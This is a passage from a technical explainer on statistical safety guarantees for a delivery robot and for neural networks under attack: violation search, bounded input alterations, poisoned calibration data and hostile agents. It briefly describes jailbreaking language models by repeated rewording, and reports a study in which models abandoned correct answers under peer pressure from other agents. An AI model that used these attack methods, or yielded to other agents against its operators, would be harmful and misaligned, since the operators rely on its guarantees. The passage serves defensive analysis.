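| Choose the distribution of runs from a known set | The usual tolerance, if the margin is wide enough for the whole set |
| Search freely after studying the policy | Nothing from sampling alone; safety over a limited region if outcomes change smoothly |
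| Corrupt some of the calibration data | The usual tolerance, if the corrupted share is known and smaller than the tolerance |

Robust calibration already handles an adversary who chooses the distribution, since its margin is wide enough for every distribution in the set.

### Searching for a violation

Suppose the robot commits a violation on 1 in 10,000 trips, on average, and the thief has a copy of its policy in a simulator. Even if he only simulates ordinary traffic at random, his chance of finding at least one violation in 10,000 trips is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. He needs only one, because he can recreate it. To certify with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 69,000 runs without a violation, so finding a violation can take less work than showing that violations are rare.

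A directed search can be much faster than random trials. Suppose a violation occurs only if the pedestrian's speed, direction, starting point and moment of stepping out each fall in one particular tenth of their range. Random trials produce that combination about once in 10,000 attempts. But if the robot passes closer whenever any one of the four is in its critical tenth, the thief can try a speed from each tenth of the range, keep the one that brings the robot closest, and then do the same for the other three, which takes at most 40 trips.

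Attacks on neural networks work similarly, by following the gradient of the network's output or mutating the most promising inputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, note that such attacks can find failures efficiently but guarantee nothing if they find none. An operator who attacks its own robot before release therefore cannot treat a failed attack as proof that the robot is safe.

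Sampling can't reveal some violations. Suppose the robot crashes only into obstacles covered with a life-size photograph of empty pavement. Nobody in ordinary traffic carries such a photograph, so the robot's violation probability there is zero and no test contains a crash. An adversary can still print the photograph and make the robot crash every day.

The same reasoning applies to language models. A developer who samples ordinary prompts can bound the fraction that produce a forbidden answer. But someone who wants such an answer can reword the request many times, or have a program do it, and share any wording that works with others. The sampled rate is a poor guide to how many attempts it takes to find one. The range of possible rewordings is also hard to limit, because two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

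### From tested points to a whole region

An operator that knows a Lipschitz constant for the outcome can extend the result of each run to nearby conditions. If safe results extended this way cover every condition the adversary can create, there is no failure for the adversary to find.

Suppose six numbers describe an encounter: the pedestrian's starting position (two numbers), speed, direction and moment of stepping out, and the robot's speed. Rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and suppose the closest approach changes by at most 2 metres per unit of distance in this space. The operator divides the space into cells 0.1 wide and makes one run at the centre of each. The farthest points in a cell are its corners, which lie 0.05 × √6, or about 0.12, from the centre, so the closest approach there can be up to about 0.25 metres smaller than at the centre. If the robot stays at least 0.75 metres from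 the pedestrian in every run, it stays at least half a metre away in every encounter in the space.

This takes a million runs. With three numbers it would take a thousand. A second pedestrian adds five more numbers and raises the total to 100 billion runs. Samari and colleagues point out this exponential growth and consider such methods suited mainly to simulators. The outcome must also depend only on the six numbers. If chance also affects it, the operator has to repeat the run in each cell, and the result is again a probability.

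Random runs can replace the grid. If the operator draws conditions uniformly from the region and the robot stays at least 0.83 metres away in all of 69,075 runs, then with 99.9% confidence it comes closer than that in at most 1 in 10,000 of the region. If it came within half a metre in some condition, it would come within 0.83 metres in every condition less than 0.165 from that one, and these conditions would fill more than 1 in 10,000 of the region. So, with the same 99.9% confidence, no such condition exists, except perhaps within 0.165 of the region's edge, and the guarantee no longer needs the 1 in 10,000 tolerance. If the robot has 10 centimetres to spare beyond the half metre instead of 33, the same argument takes about 86 million runs.

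Knowing how an input affects the result can reduce the number of runs needed. For example, if the robot always passes closer when it drives faster, the operator has to test only its top speed, which cuts the grid from a million runs to 100,000.

All these guarantees cover only an adversary limited to the six numbers. A camera image has far more, and a grid with ten values for each of just 100 pixels would need 10^100 runs. DeepPAC, a program by Li and colleagues, instead samples altered versions of one image from a region around it and uses scenario optimisation to find a linear formula that matches the network's scores to within a margin. It then checks that the formula, allowing for the margin, gives the right label throughout the region.

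The number of samples DeepPAC needs doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it can analyse ResNet50, an image classifier with almost 37 million hidden neurons. Formal verification tools typically handle hundreds to thousands. But the formula may be wrong by more than the margin in a small share of the region, and an adversary can search there. Li and colleagues prove that their property is stronger than the usual sampled one, but it still doesn't rule out a violation.

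### Inputs altered within a known limit

In *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, the original input is random, and an adversary may then alter it by at most r. The operator wants a margin that holds with probability 1−ε whatever alteration the adversary chooses.

The operator needs the *worst-case score*, the largest score a permitted alteration can produce. Suppose a thief can alter the robot's camera image by at most r, and the prediction error grows by at most L metres per unit of alteration. The worst-case score is then at most the original score plus L·r. If a margin of 0.8 metres gives 99% coverage on unaltered images and L·r is 0.3 metres, a margin of 1.1 metres gives 99% coverage under attack. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used the same inequality with a policy update in place of the attack.

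Calculating L exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) trains networks whose design keeps L at 1. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method returns a set of possible labels instead of a margin. With a 90% target and a limit of 0.02, the sets contained 111 labels on average and included the correct label for 97.4% of images. A competing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) returned all 1,000 labels and took about 660 times as long per image.

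A set of 111 labels is a clear improvement on 1,000, but it would give a robot little information about what is in front of it. The limit on the attacker's changes is also far smaller than the change made by a sticker on a lamp post. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by about five of the usual 255 steps reaches the limit.

*Randomised smoothing* allows larger limits and works for any network. The operator adds random noise to each image before passing it to the network. Because noisy versions of two similar images are hard to tell apart, the network's average behaviour can't differ much between them. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a coverage of c on unaltered images falls under attack to no less than

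Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the operator must calibrate to 96.3% to guarantee 90%, and to 99.76% to guarantee 99%. The second case takes about 425 calibration runs, compared with 99 without an adversary.

Earlier methods needed many noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, proved that one noisy copy is enough. Their method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while an earlier method with prediction sets of similar size needed almost six hours. The noise must be fresh each time, because an adversary who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

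They also tested the method on street scenes, where it marked every area that might contain a pedestrian. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of the image and the robust one marked 25.2%, for a limit of only 0.06. A robot relying on the robust method would have to treat about a quarter of its view as possibly occupied.

Another use of smoothing is to check, image by image, that no permitted alteration can change the label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace this expensive check with a cheap one that may wrongly approve altered images, but at most 5% of the time on average. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.14, they found:

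| Check | Images approved | Passes through the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap, then full if the cheap check rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The saving comes from replacing a guarantee for each image with one that holds on average over images. As in robust conformal prediction, the average is over originals that arrive by chance. With a 90% target, the margin may fail on one original in ten even without an attack. A thief who can wait for such an original, or choose the street corner, can cause failures far more often than the 10% tolerance permits.

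Operators can also attack their own calibration data and set the margin from the results. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack during calibration keeps coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. This method doesn't need worst-case bounds, but an adversary may find a better attack than the one the operator used.

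Another option is to calculate the score only from information that the adversary can't alter. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this approach to detect attacks on computer networks. The attack then leaves the score unchanged, so the guarantee holds exactly without an enlarged threshold. A robot could similarly calculate its score from its laser scanner's data if stickers fooled its camera but not the scanner.

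Massena and colleagues also bound how far the coverage of ordinary prediction sets can fall under attack, for all attack sizes at once. They found a mistake akin to overfitting in an earlier theorem of this kind, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* had repeated the mistake. They correct it with extra data not used for calibration, much as premise 1 requires.

An adversary can make the robot useless even when its guarantee is valid. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that make prediction sets as large as possible. If such an attack enlarges the robot's predicted regions until they fill the pavement, the robot stops, and the thief can walk up to it even though no margin has failed.

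### Corrupted calibration data

An adversary may also tamper with the calibration runs, for example by editing the logs. With 1,000 runs and a 10% tolerance, the margin is again the 901st smallest score. If the adversary replaces the 50 highest scores with zeros, the new 901st smallest score is the 851st smallest in the original list, so the average failure rate rises from 10% to 15%.

| Change to 50 of the 1,000 scores | Average failure rate |
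|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| 50 random scores become zero | 10.5% |
| The 50 highest scores become zero | 15.0% |
| 50 random scores become enormous | 5.3% |

Random corruption does much less harm because it leaves most of the high scores in place. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds that large outliers make the margin too wide rather than too narrow. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) similarly finds that ordinary labelling errors usually leave the guarantee intact, but errors designed by an adversary can break it.

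The damage is proportionally larger when the tolerance is small. At a 1% tolerance, replacing the 50 highest scores with zeros raises the failure rate to about 6%. An adversary can instead stop the robot by making ten of the scores infinite, which makes the margin infinite too.

If the operator knows that at most 50 scores are corrupt, it can set the margin at the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st. The 951st score in the corrupted list is never below the 901st in the original. If nobody has tampered with the data, this margin fails only 5% of the time, so the robot is more cautious than necessary. At a 1% tolerance, the operator would need the 1,041st smallest score, but there are only 1,000. With 5,099 runs, of which at most 50 are corrupt, the method works at that tolerance.

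*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) proposes splitting the calibration data into separate parts, calculating a prediction set from each, and taking a majority vote. The adversary then has to corrupt several parts to change the result. But smaller parts rule out small tolerances. Splitting 1,000 runs into 20 parts leaves 50 runs in each, too few for any tolerance below about 2%.

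### Another agent as the adversary

The adversary can also be another deployed agent. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four language models whose prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. The researchers calibrated the sets on answers the models gave without pressure, then showed the models their peers' answers. Coverage fell to 73.9% when the peers unanimously backed a wrong answer and improved when they unanimously backed the correct one. With a 99% target, coverage did not drop, but only because the sets were so large that they excluded almost nothing.

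Robust conformal prediction is designed for small alterations of an input such as an image, so it doesn't fit this attack well, where the input is an agent's message. The operator also can't treat a hostile agent as a random draw from the agents already tested.

The strongest alternative is a guarantee against every policy the other agent could follow. Suppose another company's robot can move at 2 metres per second, and the operator's robot needs one second to notice a change of course and stop. To guarantee a gap of half a metre, the operator's robot must stay 2.5 metres away, plus its own stopping distance, so it could never pass the other robot on a pavement 2 metres wide. Even that distance isn't enough if the other robot keeps coming after the operator's robot has stopped. The operator would have to weaken the constraint, for example by counting only collisions that happen while its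 own robot is moving.

A statistical guarantee permits much smaller margins. Other companies' robots usually slow down or steer away, so a margin calibrated on encounters with them might be 0.8 metres, which would let the robot pass. 688 runs without a violation, each against a new randomly drawn robot, bound the probability of a violation against the next robot drawn this way at 1%. The bound doesn't apply to a robot whose owner has studied the policy and wants a collision.

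Between these extremes, the operator can certify against a list of possible opponents. For ten known policies, a 1% tolerance and 99.9% confidence, the union bound requires 917 runs without a violation against each, or 9,170 in total. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the worst policy on the list. It doesn't cover a policy missing from the list, or an opponent that switches between policies during a run. The operator can train an opponent to cause violations and add it to the list, but somebody else may train a better one.

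Guarding against every possible opponent makes a policy less effective when nobody is hostile. If two driverless cars meet at a junction and each must allow for the other driving straight through, both wait and neither crosses.
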